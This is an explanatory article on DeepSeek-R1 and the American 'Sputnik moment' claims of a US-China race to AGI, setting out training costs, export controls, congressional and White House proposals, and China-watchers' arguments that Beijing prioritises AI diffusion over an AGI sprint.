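# DeepSeek as a "Sputnik moment": American claims of a Chinese race to AGI and the replies of China-watchers

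## DeepSeek's R1 and the comparison with Sputnik

A "Sputnik moment" is a rival's technical feat that convinces a country it is falling behind and must mobilise. The name comes from the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957, ahead of the United States. In January 2025 American investors and politicians applied the term to DeepSeek-R1, a cheap AI model from a Chinese company that came close to the best American ones. Many of them took R1 as a sign that the two countries were racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or outperforms people at all cognitive tasks. The same idea runs through the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025 as "Winning the Race". Many China-watchers, the researchers and journalists who study Chinese politics and technology, think this idea misdescribes what Beijing is doing.

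### The model, its cost and its chips

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou that Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023 as an offshoot of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which is a language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. R1 is open-weight, meaning that DeepSeek published the model's learned parameters. It did so under the permissive MIT licence, so anyone could download, run and alter the model. By September 2025 people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

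*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained the model. Its engineers started from V3, a general language model that DeepSeek had released in December 2024. They did not show it how to reason. They gave it questions in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check, drew sixteen attempts at each question, and scored each attempt against the average for its group. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its output was difficult to read and mixed English and Chinese, so the engineers added rounds of training on worked examples and human preferences to produce R1.

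DeepSeek compared R1 with the December 2024 version of o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. It took o1's scores from official reports because o1 was difficult to access from mainland China.

| Test | R1 | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics, %) | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics, %) | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE Verified (repairing real software, %) | 49.2 | 48.9 |
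| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science, %) | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code, %) | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts, %) | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 was about level with OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and contest programming, somewhat behind in science and code editing, and far behind on obscure facts. DeepSeek published these scores itself, but anyone could rerun the tests on R1 because its weights were public. Users also rated R1 highly. On 24 January it tied for first place with o1 and a Google model in the style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers.

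Most of the alarm concerned the price. Press reports, including Meyer's *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (2025), said that DeepSeek had trained R1 for less than $6 million. That figure was for V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) multiplies 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million, and states that this excludes earlier research and trial experiments. Because the figure is based on an assumed rent, it does not show what DeepSeek paid for its chips or staff. R1's own training added 147,000 hours, or $294,000, which DeepSeek disclosed only in September 2025, when the journal Nature published the R1 paper. "Under $6 million" therefore covers the final training of both models, but very little else. Estimates for the whole V3 project range from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred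 million, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

The saving was still large. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which V3 equalled or beat, took about eleven times as many hours (30.84 million) on a better chip, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). Part of the saving came from V3's design, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token (a word or piece of a word). DeepSeek's engineers also ran much of the training in low-precision arithmetic, which takes less computing power. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives an independent estimate of about 2.5 million hours for V3, using standard formulas that predict computing needs from a model's size and the amount of its training text. DeepSeek's figure is therefore plausible and consistent with the known relation between computing power and scale.

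The choice of chip mattered because US export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. In October 2022 Washington banned exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100, and Nvidia designed the weaker H800 for Chinese customers. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for V3 and 512 for R1. Nvidia confirmed it had delivered R1's chips before US restrictions took effect. DeepSeek later acknowledged it had also used A100s for preparatory experiments, and US officials had suspected it of holding H100s without authorisation.

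Some observers concluded that the controls had failed, because a model nearly as capable as the best of the day had appeared in spite of them. Others thought it too early to judge. Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University, told Meyer that the controls had so far cut China's training capacity by only 10 to 15 per cent and might need another year or two to have a serious effect. DeepSeek's chief executive saw the controls as more of an obstacle than some of their American critics did. He said that money had never been the difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

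Investors had valued Nvidia on the belief that better AI would need ever more of its best chips. On Monday 27 January 2025 its shares fell by 16.86 per cent and it lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then (Investing.com, *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns*, 2025). The wider sell-off took about $1 trillion off US stocks. The reasoning behind the sell-off was shaky. Fortune (2025) pointed to the Jevons paradox, in which people who learn to use a resource more efficiently often use more of it, and Nvidia replied that running models like R1, as opposed to training them, takes large numbers of its chips. The $5.576 million figure had also been public since December.

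### What the phrase asserts

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, a 184-pound satellite that did little except send out radio beeps. According to a confidential White House report quoted in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment* (Malik, 2025), American prestige had "sustained a severe blow". The federal government responded with an expensive crash programme of technical development, and in July 1969 two Americans walked on the moon.

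People who call a later event a Sputnik moment are claiming that it came as a surprise, that a rival has taken the lead, and that the nation must mobilise in response. The phrase is also somewhat comforting, because they know that the United States went on to reach the Moon first.

### The comparison in its users' own terms

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the comparison famous. On Sunday 26 January, the day before the market fell, he posted one sentence on X: "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment." He named no policy and gave no argument. The next morning, Hetzner (2025) wrote in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'* that China seemed to have caught up with the United States and might be about to overtake it.

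Five days after the post, Andreessen's colleague Alex Rampell published a fuller case in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (2025). He called the analogy "a bit imprecise" and thought it probably understated what had happened. A rocket that explodes takes a year to replace, he wrote, while software can reach billions of phones at once. He argued that the space race had mostly been about weapons, whereas leading AI, and especially AGI, would be a "brain layer for everything". Whoever controlled it would control the answer to questions such as what happened on 4 June 1989, the date of the Tiananmen Square killings.

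Even so, Rampell called for open models, light regulation and more start-ups rather than a crash programme. He criticised President Biden's executive order on AI, which he said had tried to limit computing power and hold back open models for fear that the Chinese would copy them. Now American companies were rushing to copy a Chinese model. He welcomed cheap AI because so many businesses could build on it.

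Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, drew a lesson closer to that of 1957. In a speech on 27 January, printed in the Congressional Record as *Artificial Intelligence*, he warned that the United States would fall behind if Congress did not lead. The next day, in *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, he told the Senate that China was "catching up" and that a country that fell behind on AI would fall behind in everything from the economy to military power. He said DeepSeek's achievement was jarring, but "nothing compared to what will happen if China beats the U.S." to AGI, which he called the ultimate goal. He asked both parties to pass legislation and make the investments needed to win.

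On the day of the crash, a week into his second term, Donald Trump told House Republicans near Miami that DeepSeek's release should be "a wake-up call for our industries", which needed to be "laser-focused on competing to win". He also saw the news "as a positive, as an asset", according to Business Standard, saying that if a Chinese company had found a faster and much cheaper method, Americans could use it and save billions. His AI adviser, David Sacks, used the occasion to defend the repeal of Biden's AI rules.

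In practice, a Sputnik moment means mobilisation, and these men disagreed about what that should involve. Schumer wanted new laws and more investment, Rampell wanted fewer rules, and Trump hoped companies could spend less.

### Objections to the analogy

Sputnik reached orbit before any American satellite, whereas R1 followed OpenAI's o1, matching it on some tests and trailing it on others. R1 therefore only narrowed the American lead. Malik wrote in his newspaper column that R1 was neither faster nor cleverer than existing chatbots and that its real novelty was economic. He is right about capability but undervalues the method a little. DeepSeek showed publicly that rewarding correct answers was enough to produce long chains of reasoning, at a time when OpenAI had not disclosed how it trained o1.

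Yasir Atalan, a data fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, raised a different objection in *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had built Sputnik largely without American expertise, while DeepSeek used American chips and drew on American research. (DeepSeek acknowledges that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it did not include them deliberately.) Cold War rivals also worked in near-total secrecy, whereas DeepSeek gave its weights away and American competitors could study them at once. Atalan added that AI advances by many small steps, with each side building on the other's, so no single launch can settle who is ahead.

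Although he rejected the analogy, he supported most of the policies urged by those who drew it. He warned that the next Chinese breakthrough might be a true Sputnik moment unless the United States invested in AI infrastructure, encouraged open-source work and overhauled its export controls.

Sputnik was a state project, so it showed something about what the Soviet government wanted and was willing to fund. R1 came from an offshoot of a hedge fund and shows much less about the Chinese government's priorities. Some Americans still suspected state involvement. One post on X, which Hetzner reproduces, called DeepSeek a Communist Party "psyop" with faked costs, and Atalan thought the government had probably orchestrated a cluster of Chinese releases before the Lunar New Year. Neither offered evidence. Rampell found the psyop charge unconvincing, given how much mathematical talent China has.

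Andreessen's firm invests in AI and defence companies, which can gain contracts and lighter rules from a sense of national emergency. Malik argued that the AI business as a whole depends on hype, and that the Sputnik talk revealed more about "American neuroses" than about DeepSeek. If a US university had produced the same model, he said, people would have praised it without panicking. Chinese state media have since made a similar point for their own reasons. In July 2026 People's Daily Online's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) blamed the label on a "Cold War mentality", although two weeks earlier Global Times' *More 'DeepSeek moments' ahead* (2026) had explained the term "DeepSeek moment" as borrowing Sputnik's logic.

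A defender of the comparison can answer much of this. Sputnik only transmitted radio beeps, and it mattered because of what Americans did next. By that standard, R1 had to shock Americans into acting, but it did not have to be the world's best model, a secret or a government project. The shock, at least, is beyond dispute. Schumer seems to have been reacting to it in his first speech, on 27 January. He spoke of "today's announcement from China", but DeepSeek had released R1 a week earlier, and the news that day was the fall in share prices. Andreessen's investments are a reason to check his premises, but they do not make his argument wrong.

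However, if R1 was a Sputnik moment because it frightened Americans, then the phrase describes their reaction and is not evidence of how strong China is or what China wants.

### Three claims about China

Most people who used the phrase "Sputnik moment" wanted to say something about China, and they still do. In *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) asked how real the race was as Trump and Xi Jinping prepared to discuss AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Talk of a race combines three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false. For instance, a country might match American models mainly to sell cheap software, and regulate its developers closely while doing so.

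The claim that China has caught up is about models, so test scores and release dates can settle it. R1 supports a narrow version of the claim, that a Chinese model nearly matched o1 in mathematics and some kinds of programming in January 2025. Later measurements are needed to show whether the gap has closed since then.

Schumer took for granted that China seeks AGI. DeepSeek mentions AGI in the opening lines of its V3 report, but one company's ambitions are weak evidence of a government's intentions. Those have to be judged from the government's plans and spending.

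The remaining claim is that China develops AI without restraint. Within a week, two Americans, Sacks and Rampell, gave contradictory accounts of Chinese regulation, each to argue for lighter rules in the United States. Sacks argued that Biden's safety rules had held American companies back while China imposed nothing similar. Meyer replied that China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies. Rampell blamed "Chinese regulatory overreach" for a collapse in the number of new Chinese start-ups.

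## Washington's case for winning a race with China

Two months before DeepSeek released R1, a commission that advises Congress called for a race to AGI. After the release, White House officials and technology executives used the rivalry with China to argue for quite different policies. Some wanted fewer rules for AI companies, some wanted more of the world to buy American technology, and some wanted to sell China fewer chips.

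### The commission's first recommendation

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is a bipartisan body that Congress created in 2000 to report on what trade with China means for national security. It cannot make policy. On 19 November 2024 its 12 members unanimously submitted USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The first of its 32 recommendations was for Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

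The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that equalled people in every domain would meet the first part of this definition but not the second, so it is unclear when the programme would have succeeded.

Two measures made the idea more concrete. Congress would give the executive branch the money and legal authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the higher of the two priority levels in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. Companies must normally accept rated orders and fill them before ordinary commercial orders, and DX orders go ahead of those with the lower rating. If a manufacturer had too few chips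 or transformers for all its customers, the AGI project would get its share first.

The commission did not put a price on its proposal, and Reuters reporter Anna Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that it offered no specific investment strategy. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea, told Axios after R1's release that the members had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He imagined contracts with AI companies, and said that the government had also built the atomic bomb and reached the Moon by contracting with industry. His version sounds less like a secret government laboratory than the name "Manhattan Project" suggests.

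The commissioners explained their reasons mainly in interviews. Jacob Helberg, also a senior adviser to the chief executive of the defence contractor Palantir, told Tong that countries that were first to exploit rapid technological change had often shifted the balance of power, and said that "China is racing towards AGI".

Kuiken's argument did not depend on that claim. He had told his colleagues to assume China could surprise them at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was further ahead than they had thought. DeepSeek fitted this expectation. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, found the timing "really quite helpful", because the new administration was considering tighter export controls.

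Axios also asked whether people might lose control of AGI. Kuiken acknowledged "risks along the way" but said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government. His answer covers who should own AGI but does not help if nobody can control it. Schriver was not worried that the administration was retreating from regulation. He was more concerned that Americans would be "asleep at the switch as China surged ahead".

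### The search for evidence of a Chinese race

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who writes about AI, searched the 793 pages and 344 endnotes of the commission's report for support for Helberg's statement. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the passages recommending that the United States race to build it. He argued that solid evidence of a Chinese race would surely have made it into the report, though he did not conclude that China was not racing. He repeated the argument in the comments under *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a post on the web forum LessWrong. He likened the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American hawks warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles at the time, compared with dozens in the United States.

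USCC's chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) described Chinese work on autonomous military vehicles, battlefield decision-making and "cognitive warfare". It also recalled earlier crash programmes, including the one that gave China an atomic bomb in 1964. This history makes a Chinese AGI programme conceivable, but it is not evidence that one exists. The chapter also found that the United States led in AI models and total computing power, and that China was having "mixed success".

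Kuiken's remarks suggest that the commission has not seen secret evidence of a Chinese race to AGI, though it receives classified briefings and puts some of what it learns in a secret annex. If he had seen such evidence, he would have had little reason to argue for acting before the intelligence agencies found a race.

A few weeks after Lovely made his criticism, DeepSeek released V3, and then R1. The LessWrong post listed him among commentators who had confidently underestimated China and never admitted it. It argued that China had "obviously caught up", whether or not it had a centralised strategy, and might even be winning because its companies published their models.

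Lovely replied that V3 and R1 were impressive but had not advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, though they might have advanced what AI could do for a given price. He conceded that part of a comment by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, which he had shared earlier, had not held up so well. He also thought DeepSeek had made the Communist Party more interested in AGI and "changed the landscape a lot", but he still saw no proof that China was racing. Asked what would persuade him, he suggested a dramatic step such as concentrating large amounts of computing power in state-owned or state-contracted projects. By that standard the United States was not racing either, although some American companies were.

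Lovely's argument is stronger than his critic's, because the critic treated a claim about the quality of Chinese models as if it settled what the government was aiming for. But Lovely's test is strict, since a government could push hard for AGI through subsidies and cheap electricity without taking over any company. The commission's own proposal, with its state contracts and priority orders, also comes close to what Lovely would count as racing. If Congress had adopted it, the United States would have met his test before there was any public evidence that China had.

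### David Sacks and the cost of rules

Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, drew the opposite lesson about the role of government. He defended the repeal of Biden's AI order in a post on X on 27 January 2025, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*. He wrote that R1 showed the AI race would be "very competitive" and that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same. (Obviously not.)"

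Trump had rescinded the order within hours of returning to the White House on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1. Sacks was therefore using the model to justify a decision already taken. R1 is also weak evidence that the order had done harm, because OpenAI had built o1 while the order was in force. Sacks needed to show that American companies would have been further ahead without it, but he did not attempt this in his post.

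A stronger form of his argument does not depend on Biden's order. If two countries are close and only the leader slows its developers down, it may lose its lead. In June 2026, after leaving office, Sacks told the television host Larry Kudlow that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts". He warned against an "FDA for AI", a regulator that would have to approve models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Fox Business reported the interview in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. It came a week after Trump had set up a voluntary scheme for companies to share certain advanced models with the government before releasing them.

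Sacks accepted some regulation. He wanted a single federal rulebook in place of differing state laws, and he described Anthropic's Mythos model as "at the level of a cyber weapon". But he thought there was very little evidence of an imminent catastrophe and called the mood around AI a "moral panic".

A three-month approval process would use up a third to a half of a six-to-nine-month lead, but only if approval delays the development of the next model as well as the sale of the finished one, and if Chinese developers face no comparable delay. The first condition need not hold, because a company waiting for permission to release a model can go on training its successor. Sacks asserted the second in January 2025 with the words "Obviously not" but did not support it, and whether it holds depends on what Chinese regulators require.

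Representative Brian Babin made much the same argument the following month in *Trump sees the China threat* (2026), describing AI as a race against China that would depend on "smart policy, not government control".

### The AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* set out the administration's full position on 23 July 2025. It described a race for global dominance in AI and argued that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" would set the world's standards. Like Andreessen in January, it invoked the space race, but it recalled that the United States had won that race and argued that it now had to win this one.

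The plan contains more than 90 federal actions, according to Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’* (2025). They fall under three pillars: faster innovation, American infrastructure for AI, and international diplomacy and security. AFP's *Trump admin unveils AI strategy to maintain US dominance* (2025) called it an "aggressive, low-regulation strategy" that sidelined environmental effects. The plan does include safety research, such as work on interpretability (finding out how models reach their outputs), model testing and protection against biological threats, according to the summary in *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies. The White House also backed open-source AI, the approach that had helped make R1 popular.

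The administration defined winning differently from the commission. At the front of the plan, Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In a White House (2025) press release, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the goal was for America to set "the technological gold standard" and for the world to keep running on American technology. Both statements describe a contest for customers and influence, without mentioning AGI.

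A contest for market share has no finish line. A country leads as long as most businesses and governments build on its chips and models, and it can lose ground to a worse but cheaper product. In a race to AGI, as the commission imagined it, the first country to reach a particular capability wins, and it might gain an advantage that no rival could undo. R1 looks more threatening in the market contest, because it was free to download and good enough for many uses. In a race to AGI, its price matters less than its release after o1.

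The two contests can also require opposite policies. A government that wants the world to depend on American technology has a reason to sell chips widely, including to countries it does not fully trust, while one that expects AGI soon and fears a rival getting it first has a reason to keep the best chips at home. It therefore matters which contest an American official means by "the AI race". Mary Ford (2025) observed in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* that the administration treated AI dominance as a foundation of national security, which makes it easy to shift from one meaning to the other.

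### Dario Amodei's race without a shock

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, believed there was a race to build very powerful AI but denied that DeepSeek had done anything startling. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published within days of the stock-market crash, he wrote that the cost of training a model to any given level of ability was already falling by perhaps a factor of four each year. A model as good as GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet should therefore have cost three or four times less to train by the time V3 appeared. He also judged V3 to be weaker than those models, by about as much as halving the training budget would explain. He concluded from the two factors that a cost about eight times lower would have been "totally normal".

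Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, so V3's $5.6 million was roughly in line with the trend of falling costs. Amodei wrote that DeepSeek had come close to American models that were seven to ten months older, for much less money. He thought V3 contained real engineering advances and was the more important of the two releases, while R1 essentially replicated o1. A Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate the expected fall in cost, which he considered new and "geopolitically significant". His numbers are estimates, and he worked for a direct competitor.

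Amodei then argued for tighter export controls. He expected companies to spend any savings on training better models, as in the Jevons paradox. He thought AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get millions of chips, both countries would have such systems, and China might put more of its talent and industry into military uses. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have them, at least for a time, and this lead might become lasting because AI can help build better AI.

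DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, a family that includes the H100 and H800, at a cost of around $1 billion. Amodei accepted that some were probably smuggled but did not think this showed that the controls had failed, since tens of thousands of chips are far easier to smuggle than millions. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (29 January 2025) took the opposite view, warning that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by pushing engineers to do more with less. Amodei replied in effect that DeepSeek had too many chips for the controls to explain its ingenuity.

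Even if Amodei was right about chips, he had shown only what China could do with enough of them. He offered no evidence that the Chinese government was trying to build AI of this kind. His argument did not strictly need any, because he feared what an authoritarian government would do with such systems if its companies produced them, whether or not the government had planned it.

People who accepted the premise of a race drew different conclusions about policy. The commission thought the United States might lack money and coordination, so it proposed a state programme. Sacks thought American companies lacked freedom, and Amodei thought China's main weakness was its supply of chips. Some people combined these positions. Alexandr Wang, the head of the software company Scale AI, responded to R1 by calling on America to "race faster" and tighten export controls.

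People can also believe in a race without wanting to go as fast as possible. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Simon Hedlin (2026) linked to a later post by Amodei, "We must pace the frontier", as a sign of growing concern about safety. A month later, in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Zoë Baird (2026) wrote that the leaders of the major frontier developers were calling for a slowdown and government regulation. She still wanted the United States to keep its lead.

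### What became of the Manhattan Project proposal

The commission did not publicly renew its call for an AGI programme among its top priorities the following year. USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) lists ten of its 28 recommendations as the most important, and none of the nine public ones asks for such a programme. The other concerns "U.S.-China advanced technology competition" and is in a classified annex, so the commission may have renewed its call there.

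The public list did include a new national goal with a deadline, "Quantum First" by 2030. The members justified it by saying they "presumed" China was racing to build code-breaking quantum computers and was probably hiding its best work. This was more careful than Helberg's remark about AGI because it openly presented the Chinese race as an assumption. On AI, the commission wanted some advanced chips to be rented to Chinese customers instead of sold. Customers would use the chips only through cloud services, whose operators would have to check who the users were and report suspicious activity.

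In November 2025 Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which he too compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order directed the Department of Energy to bring together federal supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers could use AI to make discoveries faster. It is a large state AI programme, but its stated purpose is scientific research rather than building the first AGI.

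The USCC published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) on 18 November, by which time Schriver had become the commission's chair and Kuiken its vice chair. The technology chapters covered China's use of data and its attempt to control every layer of AI, from silicon wafers to model weights. The summary of its 30 recommendations in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) includes no AGI programme. On AI, the commission proposed independent security assessments and time-limited permits for Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses, such as critical infrastructure. It also wanted companies exporting advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales would not take manufacturing capacity that American users needed.

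The commission's attention has moved from AGI to data policy, though its 2024 definition of AGI reappears in its staff paper, USCC's *Two Loops* (2026). In early 2025 Kuiken described the AGI project as a "strategic North Star". In August 2026 he was promoting a paper on Chinese data policy, and he called a national data strategy "our most important recommendation", according to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of a Reuters interview.

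Two days after the commission's report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also focused on Chinese open-weight models but made a different historical comparison. Its foreword cited Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese manufacturers whose cheap telecommunications equipment spread through small American networks despite official warnings, until Congress had to pay to remove it. The committee fears that American businesses will come to depend on Chinese AI because it is cheap and works well. Its first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative", which is close to what Rampell had wanted in January 2025.

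## The China-watchers' case that Beijing is not racing to AGI

Lovely had found nothing in the commission's 2024 report to support the claim that China was racing to AGI. Many China-watchers go further and say the evidence suggests it is not. They think Beijing mainly wants to spread AI through factories, services and government ("diffusion"), and that the companies racing to AGI are mostly American. A September 2025 article in The Wire China, *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, called the idea of a race between the two countries a "powerful, yet misleading narrative".

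Kyle Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testified to a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI but wanted to use AI as a general-purpose technology to improve a wide range of industries and services. Chinese companies were running several other races: to make models more efficient, to get more people to use them, and to build AI into physical products such as cars and robots. If everything came down to computing power and AGI, he said, the United States would hold "the decisive advantage".

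ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese politics and technology, had tested the same view a year earlier by writing a debate between two invented characters, a Believer who thinks China is racing to beat the United States to AGI and a Skeptic who doubts it. The debate is about what China wants, not whether it could succeed. By its demanding standard, someone takes AGI seriously only if they think machines will probably outdo people in essentially every kind of thinking within years rather than decades.

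### What the official documents ask for

The Believer first cites a 2017 plan in which the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The Skeptic accepts that Beijing has long been committed to AI, but replies that in those years it cared about facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and industrial automation. Its AI "megaproject" distributed only about $300 million across dozens of small research projects.

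The most important document since then is the AI+ Initiative, which the State Council issued in August 2025. It sets targets for using AI in science, industry, public services, governance and international cooperation. In a USCC staff paper of March 2026, the analyst Ngor Luong wrote that the initiative made widespread adoption the "central organizing principle" of Chinese AI development. Her description carries extra weight because the USCC had itself asked Congress to race to AGI. Beijing issued the initiative seven months after R1's release, when it could have used the model's success to announce an AGI programme.

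Public plans are limited evidence because a government can keep a programme secret and may want to sound restrained abroad. When Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition", ChinaTalk's Believer dismissed the remark as diplomacy. Plans like AI+ are better evidence than such remarks, because ministries and provinces have to act on them.

Beijing sometimes calls for mobilisation on AI. According to MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, Xi told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that the whole nation should work towards self-reliance in AI, with "independent and controllable" hardware and software. But a country that fears losing access to foreign chips would want self-reliance whether or not it hoped to build AGI.

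### The meaning of "general AI"

Part of the disagreement is about translation. In spring 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo called for the development of 通用人工智能, literally "general artificial intelligence", which translators render as either "AGI" or "general AI". Luong explains that in Chinese documents the term refers to broadly capable systems, which might match people in some or all areas but are not equated with human intelligence. The commission defined AGI by comparison with the human mind, whereas general AI is tied to development goals such as more productive factories, with a preference for models adapted to particular industries.

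ChinaTalk's Believer finds this too convenient, arguing that everyone in the field was talking about human-level AI by 2023, so the Politburo must at least have discussed it. The Skeptic answers that the party press usually explains a major announcement afterwards. About two months after the Politburo meeting, an article in People's Daily, the party's newspaper, referred to the meeting and contrasted general-purpose AI with "specialized AI". It described systems that could do many tasks and said they were still at an early stage.

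Lower-level officials seem to have understood the term the same way. The industry ministry made it a funding priority, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects it had in mind included data centres with just 1,024 advanced chips. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong also announced programmes for general AI, but the details were mostly about health care, government services, city management and self-driving cars.

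All this is good evidence of what the Politburo meant in 2023 but weaker evidence about later years. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a laboratory director who had once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in People's Daily that the world was passing from "weak AI to strong AI" and called AI the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". The Skeptic then changes the subject and never really answers him. The Chinese term is also ambiguous enough to help both sides. It is broad enough to cover useful industrial software, but that breadth means nobody can rule out AGI from the word alone.

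### Whether DeepSeek was a turning point

The Believer's best argument is that R1 changed Beijing's mind. The two characters agree on most of the facts from early 2025 but interpret them in opposite ways.

| Fact | Believer | Skeptic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek's founder met Premier Li Qiang and Xi within weeks of R1 | The state now takes DeepSeek seriously | Beijing was showing support for private business, and hardware makers such as Huawei and BYD got the best seats |
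| The Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) for AI over five years | The country is committing itself, with computing centres a priority | The money also covers robots, biomanufacturing and new materials, and state banks avoid risky research |
| No Chinese company had a cluster of 100,000 AI chips | Export controls kept the chips out of reach | China had enough chips but scattered them, because no investor believed in AGI enough to gather them |
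| The state began a $47 billion round of chip funding | China is going all in | Ordinary economic or military aims would also justify it |

Liang Wenfeng and the premier reportedly discussed the government's annual work report when they met, so the finished report is a useful test of whether Beijing is racing to AGI. It repeated the previous year's mention of AI+ and called for wide use of large models and for phones and computers with AI built in. If Liang had asked for a national push towards AGI, the report did not include one.

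Some investors did change their minds. In February 2025 Allen Zhu, a well-known Chinese venture capitalist who had called believers in AGI "delusional" a year before, said DeepSeek was "almost making me believe in AGI". But Liang complained that Chinese investors wanted quick returns. Apart from DeepSeek, which its parent company funded, no major Chinese AI start-up was then worth more than $3.3 billion.

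ChinaTalk's writers judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially about the government, which had no central AGI project and treated AI as one priority among several. They thought DeepSeek had added momentum, though most of it was going into applications. They said they would change their minds if the government or large investors concentrated resources on a radical scale and talked differently about AGI in public.

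### A crash programme for chips

Chan says China does have something like a Manhattan Project, but for making semiconductors. He told Congress that Beijing was trying to bring almost every part of the chip supply chain into the country. The latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to get around American controls, and Huawei coordinates a network of factories and toolmakers. Reuters found a prototype of the most advanced kind of chip-printing machine in a Shenzhen laboratory.

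The chip programme shows that Beijing still runs crash programmes and that outsiders can detect them. An AGI project might be easier to hide, since it could use ordinary data centres, but the lack of any comparable sign of one is still some evidence that it doesn't exist.

Luong leaves open whether China focuses on diffusion because it prefers to or because it lacks the chips for anything else. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan thinks both are true. He also reports that when Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, Beijing restricted imports to protect its own chip industry. A government that expected AGI within a few years and wanted to get there first would surely have bought all the H200s it could. Beijing instead put long-term independence ahead of immediate computing power. This is strong evidence against a sprint, but it is consistent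 with a slower pursuit of AGI.

### Founders who want AGI, and CSET's objection

Chinese companies are a different matter. Liang has said of DeepSeek, "Our destination is AGI." Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the technology group Alibaba, calls AGI his company's ultimate goal and expects it to do more than 80 per cent of what people can do. (That would fall short of the commission's definition.)

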